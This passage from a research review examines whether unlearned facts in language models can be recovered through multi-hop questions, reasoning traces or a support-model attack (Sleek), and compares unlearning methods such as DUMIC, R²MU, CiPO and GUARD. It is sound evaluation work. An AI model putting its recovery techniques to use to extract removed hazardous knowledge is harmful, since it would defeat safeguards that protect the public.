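| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 26.8 | 51.9 | 41.8 |

The score depends on how the question leads to the fact, but multi-hop questions don't always recover more. Across 18 combinations of six methods and three models, chain questions showed less forgetting than direct questions in ten cases and more in eight. This mixed result is unsurprising, since a chain gives the model more chances to go wrong. Elimination questions were more consistent, showing less forgetting than direct questions in 12 cases and the same amount in one.

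Guessing could explain part of this. Suppose a model answers 90% of some type of question correctly before unlearning, and would get half of them right by guessing. If unlearning removes the knowledge completely, the score is $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or about 44%. Questions that rule out most of the alternatives, or have yes-or-no answers, will therefore tend to score lower than open ones, even if the knowledge was removed equally well. The continent question has a similar weakness, since Louis Joseph's name alone suggests Europe.

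Some scores are negative. On Llama, a method called Attention-Shifting scored −54.8% for questions that apply a general rule, which means the model answered 54.8% more of them correctly after unlearning than before. It can't have learned the facts it was being trained to forget, so the change must be in how it answers.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built another benchmark from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense associations. They unlearned each fact using only a direct question, and kept paraphrases, reversed questions and multi-hop questions, which take two or three steps, for testing. On Llama-3-8B, NPO reached a forgetting score of 0.635 on direct questions but only 0.406 on multi-hop ones. Their own method, NEDS, adds a penalty for changing the answers to ten related questions. It scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-hop questions, but 0.725 on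 reversed ones.

NEDS appears to remove a fact thoroughly with little damage to other facts. The score for facts it was supposed to keep was 0.698, compared with 0.728 before unlearning. However, Dahal and colleagues chose those facts to be far from the target, more than three steps away in the graph and involving a different type of relation. This ensures that they can't be used to infer the target, but it also leaves out the facts that unlearning is most likely to damage. Strangely, NPO's score for kept facts was 0.938, well above that of the untouched model, so the score can't be a simple count of the facts that survived.

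### Cutting the paths

If developers know which facts support a target fact, they can look for the smallest change that blocks the deduction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called DUMIC. In the paper's example, anyone who knows that Ron and Ginny Weasley have the same parents can infer that they are siblings.

DUMIC first prompts the model about Ron, then about the people and things in its answers, and so on, looking for chains of facts that end at Ginny. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading words from a model's intermediate layers, to find names that are represented inside the model but missing from its reply. Another model checks whether each chain supports the target. Finally, DUMIC selects a set of facts to unlearn, called a minimum cut in graph theory, that breaks every remaining chain.

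Suppose the model knows both children's relationships to their father and mother, with these confidences:

- Arthur is Ron's father: 0.9
- Arthur is Ginny's father: 0.7
- Molly is Ron's mother: 0.8
- Molly is Ginny's mother: 0.6

One chain goes through Arthur and another through Molly. Breaking both requires removing one fact from each, and the pair with the lowest total confidence is Ginny's two relationships, at 1.3. DUMIC minimizes this total, so it tends to remove facts in which the model has low confidence. But the total doesn't reflect what users need, and they may care a great deal about one of those facts.

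Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that had the most supporting chains. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The table gives the results with NPO. "Nearby answers" is the share of answers about closely connected facts, outside the supporting chains, that stayed the same.

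| Model | Facts unlearned | Chains broken | Nearby answers | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
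| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

Removing every supporting fact severely damaged Gemma. All its nearby answers changed and it scored zero on the reasoning test, although its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 76% to 73%. Its perfect score for broken chains is therefore not evidence of selective forgetting. The minimum cut avoided this damage, but on Qwen it still doubled the share of nearby answers that changed, from 11% to 22%, not counting the supporting facts that DUMIC removed on purpose.

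A target can have a high score for broken chains and still be deducible, because the score is an average. Qwen's 100 targets had 3,197 supporting chains in the researchers' reference graph, or about 32 each. If unlearning broke 30 of a target's 32 chains, the target would score 0.94, but anyone who found either of the other two could still deduce it. The search also missed some chains. It found 2,618 valid ones on Qwen and 1,376 on Gemma, compared with 3,197 and 2,794 in the reference graph.

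Removing more facts at once worked less well. The average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less thoroughly. A real body of dangerous knowledge would contain far more than 200 facts, and there would be no reference graph for checking what the search had missed.

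### Inference during training

The deductions discussed so far happen after unlearning, when someone combines the kept facts. A model might also make the inference during training and store the conclusion in its weights. Data filtering could then fail even if developers removed every document that states a fact, because the model could still learn it from hints spread across the remaining documents.

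*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability, which it calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Inductive" means that the model has to combine many observations, and "out-of-context" means that it sees them only during training, with none in the prompt when it answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further training on five tasks and allowed no chain-of-thought. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

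| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a numbered city to known cities | Which city it is | Named correctly 56% of the time |
| Coins | Outcomes of coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a slight lean towards the right value |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Most simple definitions correct, trouble with harder ones |
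| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

In the locations task, "City 50337" was Paris. The training examples gave its distance only from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added, so no single example identified it. After training, the model could name the city and answer questions about its country and typical food.

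The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without written reasoning, it did worse on every task. If the trained model had been recalling examples and combining them as it answered, having them in the prompt should have helped. Once the weights contain the conclusion, the model needs no long computation to recover it, so a test that looks only for lengthy reasoning would miss the earlier inference.

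The conditions were favourable, though. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all in much the same format and with nothing irrelevant mixed in, whereas ordinary training data is much messier. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to deduce dangerous knowledge this way, since that would take far more complex inferences. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but both models are now several generations old.

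Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that a model had almost no ability to deduce a new fact from just two facts it had been trained on. They invented people with names like ReverentDawn, gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010, and trained Llama 2 13B on facts about them. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from those facts. In one version, they put the same facts in the prompt. In another, they used worked examples to teach the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

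| Inference | Chance | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt | Facts written out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years → whether they match | 50 | 50.8 | 100 | 93.5 |
| One person's birth year, and who shares it → the other's birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Two pairs who share a birth year → whether a third pair does | 50 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text barely helped, and neither did thousands of examples of the inference. Four other models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, gave similar results.

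The two studies may have tested different things. In the locations task, thousands of examples all push the weights towards one value, because knowing that the city is Paris makes each example easier to predict. Combining two facts doesn't make any of Hu and colleagues' training examples easier to predict, so training doesn't encourage the model to combine them. The difference in model size may matter too.

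Writing the facts out first worked well when the question named both people. It failed when the model had to supply a third person's name, which it never got right. This may be partly due to how the model learned the relations, since the sample questions ask whether two named people share a birth year and give it no practice in supplying a missing name.

EDU-RELAT has the same feature, because its questions give both names and ask for the relationship. To answer who Wyatt is to Camila, an unlearned model would have to recall Xavier, whom the question doesn't mention. A small model might well fail at that step even though it retains both facts it needs. Someone who had already extracted those facts could skip that step.

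## Does chain-of-thought reasoning bring back unlearned knowledge?

A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps that a direct answer skips. For example, it can write down who Wyatt's father is before answering how Wyatt is related to Camila. An unlearned model might recover other removed facts in the same way. Several groups of researchers have looked for this since 2025, but they don't all define recovery the same way.

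Suppose developers have removed an author's birthplace, Lisbon, from a model. The model might still mention Lisbon in its reasoning trace and then answer "I don't know", so anyone who can read the trace learns the fact. A separate claim is that reasoning makes the final answer correct more often. Testing this requires comparing the same unlearned model with and without reasoning. The strongest claim is that reasoning rebuilds a fact that was absent from the weights, which requires evidence that the weights didn't already hold it. Most of the published results are about what traces reveal.

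### What the trace gives away

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning traces to TOFU's 4,000 questions about fictional authors. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be about a real author, then collected the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the new question. GPT-4o then wrote a trace in the same style for the fictional author. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the traces and answers, and then tried to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

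It is harder to score a trace than a short answer. A model can go through the same steps in a different order, which lowers the word overlap with the original trace although nothing has been forgotten. It can also repeat the original opening sentence and then wander off, which keeps the overall similarity high. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare traces step by step. If the original trace has steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the new one has steps $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the score is

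$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, \text{sim}(s_i, t_j)$$

The researchers match each original step with the most similar new step, wherever it appears, and score the similarity once by word overlap and once by meaning. GPT-4o also rates, from 0 to 1, how far the trace retains or hints at the forgotten answer. They subtract each of the three scores from 1 and take the harmonic mean of the results, so a higher value means more forgetting. Answers get a similar combined score.

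The gap between forgetting in answers and forgetting in traces was largest when the model was trained to answer "I don't know" while the training examples kept their original traces. With 1% of the data to forget, the forgetting score was 0.92 for answers and 0.08 for traces. This is unsurprising, because the training objective rewarded the model for declining to answer after a trace containing the fact, but didn't score the trace itself.

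The 0.08 doesn't mean that the traces kept 92% of the facts, because a harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component. A trace that scored 0.97 on one similarity measure and only 0.5 on the other two would also come out at 0.08. Here, though, all three measures agreed in direction.

The forgetting score of 0.92 is also higher than ignorance alone would produce. Before the model had learned anything about these authors, its answers on the largest forget set had a word-overlap score of 0.40, because plausible wrong answers share words with right ones. A forgetting score of 0.92 requires an overlap below about 0.21. One would expect such low overlap from a model that has learned to refuse. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, even the refusals mostly failed, and the answer score fell to 0.26.

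Wang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, looked for the same problem after RMU, the method that garbles activations on hazardous text. They gave WMDP questions to two reasoning models and had OpenAI's o3-mini sort each trace into one of four categories:

- irrelevant content or unrelated reasoning
- additional facts or inferences relevant to the question or answer
- correct elimination of at least one wrong option
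- content that indicates, supports or analyses the correct answer

Only an irrelevant trace counts as forgotten, and the other three categories count as leaks.

| Model | Leaking traces before RMU | Leaking traces after RMU | Correct answers before RMU | Correct answers after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 72.5% | 19.7% | 61.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 86.5% | 31.2% | 75.7% | 30.6% |

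RMU removed most of the leakage, but about one in five of the smaller model's traces still contained relevant content, which could be anything from a background fact to the correct answer. Some of it might be ordinary biology that the model was supposed to keep, but how much is unknown because there is no retrained reference model for comparison.

The leaks also did little to improve accuracy. If the models had answered correctly whenever a trace leaked and guessed among the four options otherwise, the smaller model would have scored about 40% and the larger one about 48%, but both scored about 31%. Either many of the leaks revealed too little to determine the answer, or the models failed to use them.

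Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, measured leakage more specifically by checking whether the trace names the person the model was meant to forget. Their questions describe someone without naming them, then ask which of several other facts is about the same person. They chose questions on which the original Qwen3-8B always named the person in its trace and always answered correctly. After unlearning with three different methods, the model still named the person in 90% to 94% of traces.

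Two of those methods hardly worked even on direct questions. Gradient ascent lowered the overlap score on these questions only from 0.31 to 0.27, and a variant that also trains on retained data lowered it to 0.28. NPO is more informative because it lowered the score to 0.11, yet the name still appeared in 92% of traces.

A fall in leakage isn't always a sign of forgetting. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) includes results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Four standard methods reduced its leakage rate for people in the forget set from 78.5% to between 61% and 70%. For people the model was supposed to remember, the same measure fell from 81.2% to between 64% and 68%. With three of the four methods, the drop was larger for the people to be remembered, so general damage could explain much of the change.

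### Turning the reasoning off

Yoon and colleagues found that turning reasoning off often made forgotten answers more likely to return, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning were bringing them back. They tested their unlearned models with normal reasoning, with an empty reasoning trace, and with a trace containing only a short remark that the model could answer without much thought. For most unlearning methods, the overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten ones fell steadily during unlearning when the models reasoned normally. It fell more slowly with an empty or minimal trace, and sometimes ended up higher.

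The clearest case was a method that trains the model to write "I don't know" in both the reasoning trace and the answer. After four passes through the training data, the model appeared to have forgotten everything when it could reason normally, but when the researchers suppressed the trace, its answers still overlapped heavily with the ones it was meant to forget.

The model had probably learned to refuse after writing a particular kind of trace. An empty trace put it in a situation that the training hadn't covered, so it gave the old answer. Similarly, the erased image generators avoid churches when the prompt contains the word but can still draw them from an unusual starting point. The knowledge was still in the weights, and reasoning helped to hide it, so a tester who always let the model think at length would have missed it.

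Zhou, Cong and colleagues (2026) responded in *STaR* by proposing a score for how consistently a model forgets with full, short and no reasoning. They used the same 8-billion-parameter model and benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also tried an empty trace, which made almost no difference. On the 8-billion-parameter model, answer accuracy was 30.7% with normal reasoning and 30.8% with the empty trace, while leakage fell only from 19.7% to 18.9%. But this comparison can't show what reasoning contributed, because the model tended to reason anyway on biology questions, although an empty trace often prevents this in mathematics and programming.

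Two findings still suggest that reasoning can help in some cases. In a test on 50 of Maharjan and Liu's questions, preventing the model from writing the person's name cut accuracy from 100% to 63%, so writing the name in the trace seems to help the model answer. Calderon and colleagues, who tested models that had not undergone unlearning, found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for obscure topics and by 11 for popular ones. Reasoning may also help a model recall an unlearned fact that is still in the weights, since that fact is likewise stored but hard to reach.

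The comparison is limited. Obscure facts are hard to recall because they rarely appeared in the training data, whereas unlearning trains the model away from the answer. Unlearning can also teach the model to make things up, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a trace containing an invented fact was much more likely to end in a wrong answer. An unlearned model that starts with a false statement about an author may move further from the truth as it reasons.

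### Is the gap between trace and answer a sign of hidden memory?

A forgotten fact can turn up more often in reasoning traces than in answers. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether this gap shows that the weights hold a hidden memory of the fact, and whether the size of the gap measures that memory.

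They invented 60 authors and gave each a short biography containing a distinctive phrase that was unlikely to appear anywhere else. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to restate the biography in its trace and then give it as the answer. Next they applied NPO to the answers alone, so nothing in the unlearning objective discouraged the model from writing the biography in its trace. To test the model, they supplied the first six words of each phrase and checked whether the full phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer. The gap is

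$$\Delta = \text{share of traces with the phrase} - \text{share of answers with the phrase}$$

After the longest unlearning run, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers, a gap of $+0.23$. For 14 authors, the phrase appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In 12 of these cases, the answer repeated the six words from the prompt and stopped. Unlearning had apparently trained the model to end its answer early.

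Li and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's own trace. The replacements included a short sentence about completing a fact about the author, which did not contain the phrase, and an empty trace. They also repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, which changes the random parts of training. The table shows the share of answers that contained the phrase.

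| Model | Own trace | Short replacement | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed, before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| First seed, after unlearning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Second seed, after unlearning | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the first seed, the answers depended heavily on the trace. Swapping it lowered the recovery rate from 0.60 to 0.37, a drop as large as the gap. A natural explanation is that the model wrote the phrase in its trace and then copied it, but the drop may have other causes. The swap changed the length and style of the trace as well as its content, and it disrupted the model's answers to ordinary questions about the authors.

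On the second seed, the swap had the opposite effect. Removing the model's own trace raised recovery to 100%, the pattern Yoon and colleagues found. The two models differed only in the random seed, yet reasoning seemed to help one recover the phrase and to stop the other from giving it. Because results can vary this much between seeds, a single unlearning run isn't enough to tell whether reasoning raises accuracy.

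The gap is no better as a measure of memory. It was similar on the first and second seeds, at $+0.23$ and $+0.18$, but with an empty trace the first model gave the phrase 20% of the time and the second 98% of the time. A gap of zero is equally hard to interpret. The gap was zero before unlearning, because the phrase appeared in every trace and every answer, and zero again after long runs of gradient ascent, because the phrase appeared in none of them.

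The gap also depends on what the training traces contained. Li and colleagues trained a second version of the model on traces with a bland sentence in place of the biography, and a third on empty traces. Neither developed a positive gap after unlearning, although the unlearning objective for the answers was the same.

The measurement can also go wrong when a model omits the closing marker that the software uses to separate trace from answer. After unlearning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B left the marker out of at least 60% of its responses. Li and colleagues counted each such response entirely as answer, which gave a gap of $-0.92$. Counting it entirely as trace would have given $+0.92$ for the same text. NPO hadn't made this model forget anything in the first place, since the phrase appeared in 100% of its responses.

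So neither the presence nor the absence of a gap proves whether a hidden memory remains. The leaked phrases are better evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the trace may be echoing a template from training instead of revealing what the weights retain. But each author's template contained that author's invented biography, and the prompt supplied only six words of it. If the rest of the phrase appeared in the trace, it must have come from the weights, even if it was an echo. An echo doesn't show how well the model could use that information in an answer, though.

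Li and colleagues also measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct when they supplied all the correct tokens before it. After unlearning, it was correct 90% to 96% of the time on the first seed, depending on the trace, and over 99% of the time on the second. Even at 96% per token, a model would produce a whole ten-token phrase correctly only about two thirds of the time, so it can fail to produce a phrase even when it can predict most of the tokens. The researchers didn't run the same test with phrases belonging to the wrong author, so they treat the result as a consistency check and not as proof of memory.

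### When another model does the reasoning

*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that 62.5% of the prompts generated by its attack, Sleek, recovered Harry Potter facts from an unlearned Llama model.

In Sleek, the step-by-step reasoning takes place in a support model that still has the knowledge. This model receives a question from the forget set and reasons its way to the answer. The attack then splits the reasoning into separate facts and turns each into a new question. People check the questions and extend the list of keywords that count as signs of recovery. The unlearned model then receives the questions, and it doesn't have to reason about them at length. Sleek therefore tests whether removed knowledge survives when someone breaks a question into well-chosen parts, much like the multi-hop tests in the previous section. It doesn't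 show that an unlearned model can reason its way back to a fact.

This makes Sleek more useful for auditing than for stealing secrets. Developers usually still have the original model and can use it to find weak points in the unlearned one. An attacker whose support model already knows how to make a weapon wouldn't need to question a model that has unlearned it.

The abstract also misattributes the headline figure of 62.5% to a version of the Who's Harry Potter method. In the results tables, that figure is the rate for direct questions after Opt-Out, a method that mostly teaches the model to refuse.

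| Method and model | Direct questions | Implied | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out, Llama | 62.5% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Who's Harry Potter, Llama | 27.5% | 37.5% | 40% | 34% |
| Opt-Out, Mistral | 40% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| UnStar, Mistral | 15% | 17.5% | 0% | 13% |

After Opt-Out, direct questions recovered the most knowledge, although they require the least inference. After Who's Harry Potter, indirect questions recovered the most. As with the six question types in the previous section, no one form of question always works best. Qian and colleagues found that multi-hop questions often recovered more than single-hop ones after a little further training, but that training changes the model's weights.

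The scoring is also generous in what it counts as recovered knowledge. Some of the generated questions already contain the name Hogwarts, so a reply that repeats it may have recovered nothing. Sinha and colleagues also count RMU as failing on every question, although their sample of its output is a long string of words like "frog" and "bird" with no facts about Harry Potter. RMU failed there because it made the model unusable, not because the model recovered removed knowledge.

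### Absent facts, longer thinking and larger models

None of these studies shows that reasoning can rebuild a fact that was absent from the weights. Yoon and colleagues first taught the facts to their model, and their main comparison does not include a reference model retrained without them. Wang and colleagues had no comparison model that had never seen the hazardous material. Li and colleagues invented phrases that nobody could deduce, so any recovery comes from residual knowledge.

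The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' work with invented people. A model could usually compare these people's birth years once it had written them out. This shows that a model can re-derive a simple fact from facts it has kept, but testing whether unlearned models do this with removed facts would require comparing them with a retrained reference model.

A search of research preprints up to early December 2026 also found no experiment that varied how many tokens one unlearned model could use for reasoning and measured the change in its accuracy on the forget set. The closest is Yoon and colleagues' comparison of full, minimal and empty traces, which often favours less reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues' filler experiment did vary length, but only with ordinary facts. Nobody seems to know whether an unlearned model's accuracy would also rise and then decline, or whether more thinking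 would just give it more chances to produce the refusal it has learned. Drawing many samples is a different way to use computation and needs its own tests.

The same search found no test of trace leakage after unlearning in a language model with more than 14 billion parameters. Unlearning can be applied to larger models. For example, *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) includes results for a model with 32 billion parameters, and Qian and colleagues scored the answers of another model that size. But work on unlearning in reasoning models has continued to use small models. *REDaCT*, from October 2026, uses models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

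Wang and colleagues' larger model leaked more than their smaller one after RMU, 31.2% against 19.7%. But it also leaked more before RMU and belongs to a different model family, so these two results can't establish that leakage increases with model size. Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show that reasoning helps much larger models recall ordinary facts. We don't know whether it would also help them recall unlearned facts, and outside researchers can't unlearn anything from those models because the companies don't release the weights.

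## Can a reasoning model be made to forget in its reasoning as well as its answers?

A model's reasoning trace can contain information that is missing from its answer, so several groups have designed unlearning methods for reasoning models. These methods have to remove the target information from both the trace and the answer without damaging the model's ability to reason about other topics.

Older unlearning methods can badly damage a reasoning model. When Wang and colleagues applied NPO to a model with 14 billion parameters, its accuracy fell to zero on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH-500 (a wider range of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%, and a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. RMU did less damage, but it still cut the average across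 the three tests from 65.7% to 48.9%.

### Training traces that end in doubt

Yoon and colleagues tried three ways of teaching a model to say "I don't know". Answer IDK changes only the model's answer, and the facts it was meant to forget still appeared in its reasoning trace. Direct IDK replaces the whole trace with a short refusal, so the model doesn't reason about the question. Reasoned IDK trains the model on a new trace in which it considers the question sensibly, fails to reach a conclusion and ends with a refusal.

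If $q$ is the question, $c_{\text{idk}}$ the new trace and $a_{\text{idk}}$ the refusal, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(c_{\text{idk}}, a_{\text{idk}} \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\ell_r$$

This loss doesn't include the original trace. Training makes the refusal more likely, and the original trace becomes less likely only because the two compete for probability.

Reasoned IDK gave the best balance of the three in Yoon and colleagues' tests, but later results are less encouraging. *REDaCT* used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether each answer contained the forgotten fact. After Reasoned IDK, 32.5% of answers leaked the fact when the forget set was 1% of the data, and 83.5% did when it was 10%. *REDaCT* stopped training before the model's general usefulness fell below a set level, so longer training might have removed more knowledge but reduced that usefulness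 further.

### Scrambling the trace

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, extends RMU to reasoning. They split each hazardous text into $N$ segments, prompt the model to reason about each one, and collect the resulting traces $r_1, \dots, r_N$. They then push the activations on those traces towards the same kind of random target that RMU uses:

$$\ell_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u \big\rVert^2\right]$$

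A second term rehearses ordinary reasoning. On worked mathematics problems, it penalises any change from the original model's activations:

$$\ell_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert M_\theta(r) - M_{\theta_0}(r) \big\rVert^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$. The table shows the results on WMDP, the average of the three reasoning tests, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

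| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without rehearsal | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
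| 14B, R²MU without rehearsal | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

R²MU almost eliminated the leaks, and rehearsal preserved nearly all of the reasoning ability. Without rehearsal, the smaller model solved no problems, yet its MMLU score was within a point of the scores after RMU and full R²MU, so comparing the three unlearned versions only on MMLU would not have revealed the damage.

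The leakage figure has a blind spot too, because a trace of pure gibberish counts as irrelevant and therefore as forgotten.

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, from December 2025, reports that R²MU severely damaged reasoning and often left models repeating "wait" or "thinking". However, the paper tested a version adapted to models that take images as well as text, and this version caused little forgetting. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on classification questions about the people to be forgotten fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. Poor tuning could explain both the damage and the weak forgetting. The paper also presents a rival method, R-MUSE, which relies on activation steering.

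Text-only models provide stronger evidence of collapse. In the *REDaCT* tests on R-TOFU, the benchmark that pairs questions about fictional authors with reasoning traces, R²MU produced incoherent output on at least 95% of questions about the authors to be forgotten. One trace consisted of about 1,500 punctuation marks and never reached an answer.

However, the 8-billion-parameter model in those tests was already failing at mathematics before any unlearning. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) report in *CiPO* that this publicly released R-TOFU model scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model it was built from scored 61.6%. They trained a replacement that scored 61.7%, and after R²MU it still scored between 49% and 57%, but it also forgot much less. *REDaCT* did report that R²MU collapsed on a second model, with 7 billion parameters, but didn't give that model's mathematics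 scores.

These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. R²MU scrambles activations on the forgotten subject and protects them on mathematics, so a model could solve algebra problems normally and still produce gibberish when asked about a forgotten author. The outcome also depends on how strongly the activations are scrambled, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their extra loss terms make the method harder to tune.

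R-TOFU's original scores can hide a collapse because they reward any trace that differs from the forgotten one. *REDaCT* compared R²MU's traces with its own method's coherent refusals on 400 questions. On 385 of them, R²MU's collapsed trace was scored as less similar to the forgotten trace, although neither output contained the forgotten facts.

### Replacing the fact with a false one

Li and colleagues' method, CiPO, trains a model to give a different answer instead of refusing. For each forgotten question, the model first invents a false answer and then writes a trace that leads to it. After some ordinary training on these examples, the main phase begins. In each round, the model answers the forgotten questions again, and training makes it prefer the invented response $y^+$ to its latest one $y^-$. The preference loss, called SimPO, is

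$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{b}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+\mid q) - \frac{b}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^-\mid q) - m\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $b$ and $m$ are constants. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring a response just because it is short. Repeated sampling lets training target leaks that appear only after the first ones have gone. Two further terms keep training the model on the invented responses and the retain set.

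The next table gives Li and colleagues' results for forgetting 10% of R-TOFU. Higher is better in every column, but the forgetting scores are the flawed kind described above.

| Method | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Usefulness on other questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 61.7% |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0% |
| R²MU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 56.6% |
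| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 58.8% |

CiPO did the least damage, but R²MU scored higher on trace forgetting. The zero for Reasoned IDK needs checking, because every older method in this comparison scored zero on GSM8K, as did the damaged public model. Li and colleagues state that they used their repaired model throughout, but we would also expect zeros if the older methods had started from the public one. A different group, discussed next, found that refusal training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score only from 55% to 47%.

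Li and colleagues also chose 260 questions about real people that their model could answer, and tried to make it forget the answers to half of them. Accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 32%, and the average leak score for traces fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half stayed at about 80%. In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim complete removal from both traces and answers, but these figures don't support that claim.

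Li and colleagues argue for protecting people's privacy by teaching a model false answers, because consistent refusals reveal which facts the developers removed. A retrained reference model also often guesses, like the one that gave a plausible but wrong name for a Tokyo-born author in TOFU. A model that invents an answer may therefore be closer to the classic standard than one that refuses. But confident false statements about real people can also cause harm.

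### Refusing without falling apart

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, count invented facts as a failure. They want the model to reason coherently, disclose nothing and then refuse, and their method has three stages:

1. They collect the model's own responses to the forgotten questions, and another language model rewrites each one so that the reasoning turns towards uncertainty and ends in a refusal.
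2. They freeze the original model and train a short sequence of guidance vectors, which they add to the prompt, until the model gives the rewritten responses.
3. They train a copy of the model to match the guided model's token probabilities without the guidance vectors.

The second stage averages the loss over the trace and over the answer separately, then weights the two averages equally, because the trace is much longer and would otherwise dominate. Another term keeps predictions on retained questions close to the original predictions.

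Yan and colleagues also score how natural the response is. A response scores zero if its reasoning trace has no end or if it is heavily repetitive, and a language model judges the rest for coherence and invented facts. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 5% of R-TOFU. The last column averages scores on MATH-500, GPQA and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

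| Method | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Natural response | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Refusal training | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| R²MU | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

GUARD is clearly the best of these at refusing coherently, though it was trained to produce the behaviour that earns a high naturalness score. GPT-5.4-mini is both the main rewriter and the judge, but using a small Llama model as the rewriter lowered naturalness only from 0.92 to 0.90 in a test where 1% of the data was to be forgotten. GUARD also scored well on a 14-billion-parameter model.

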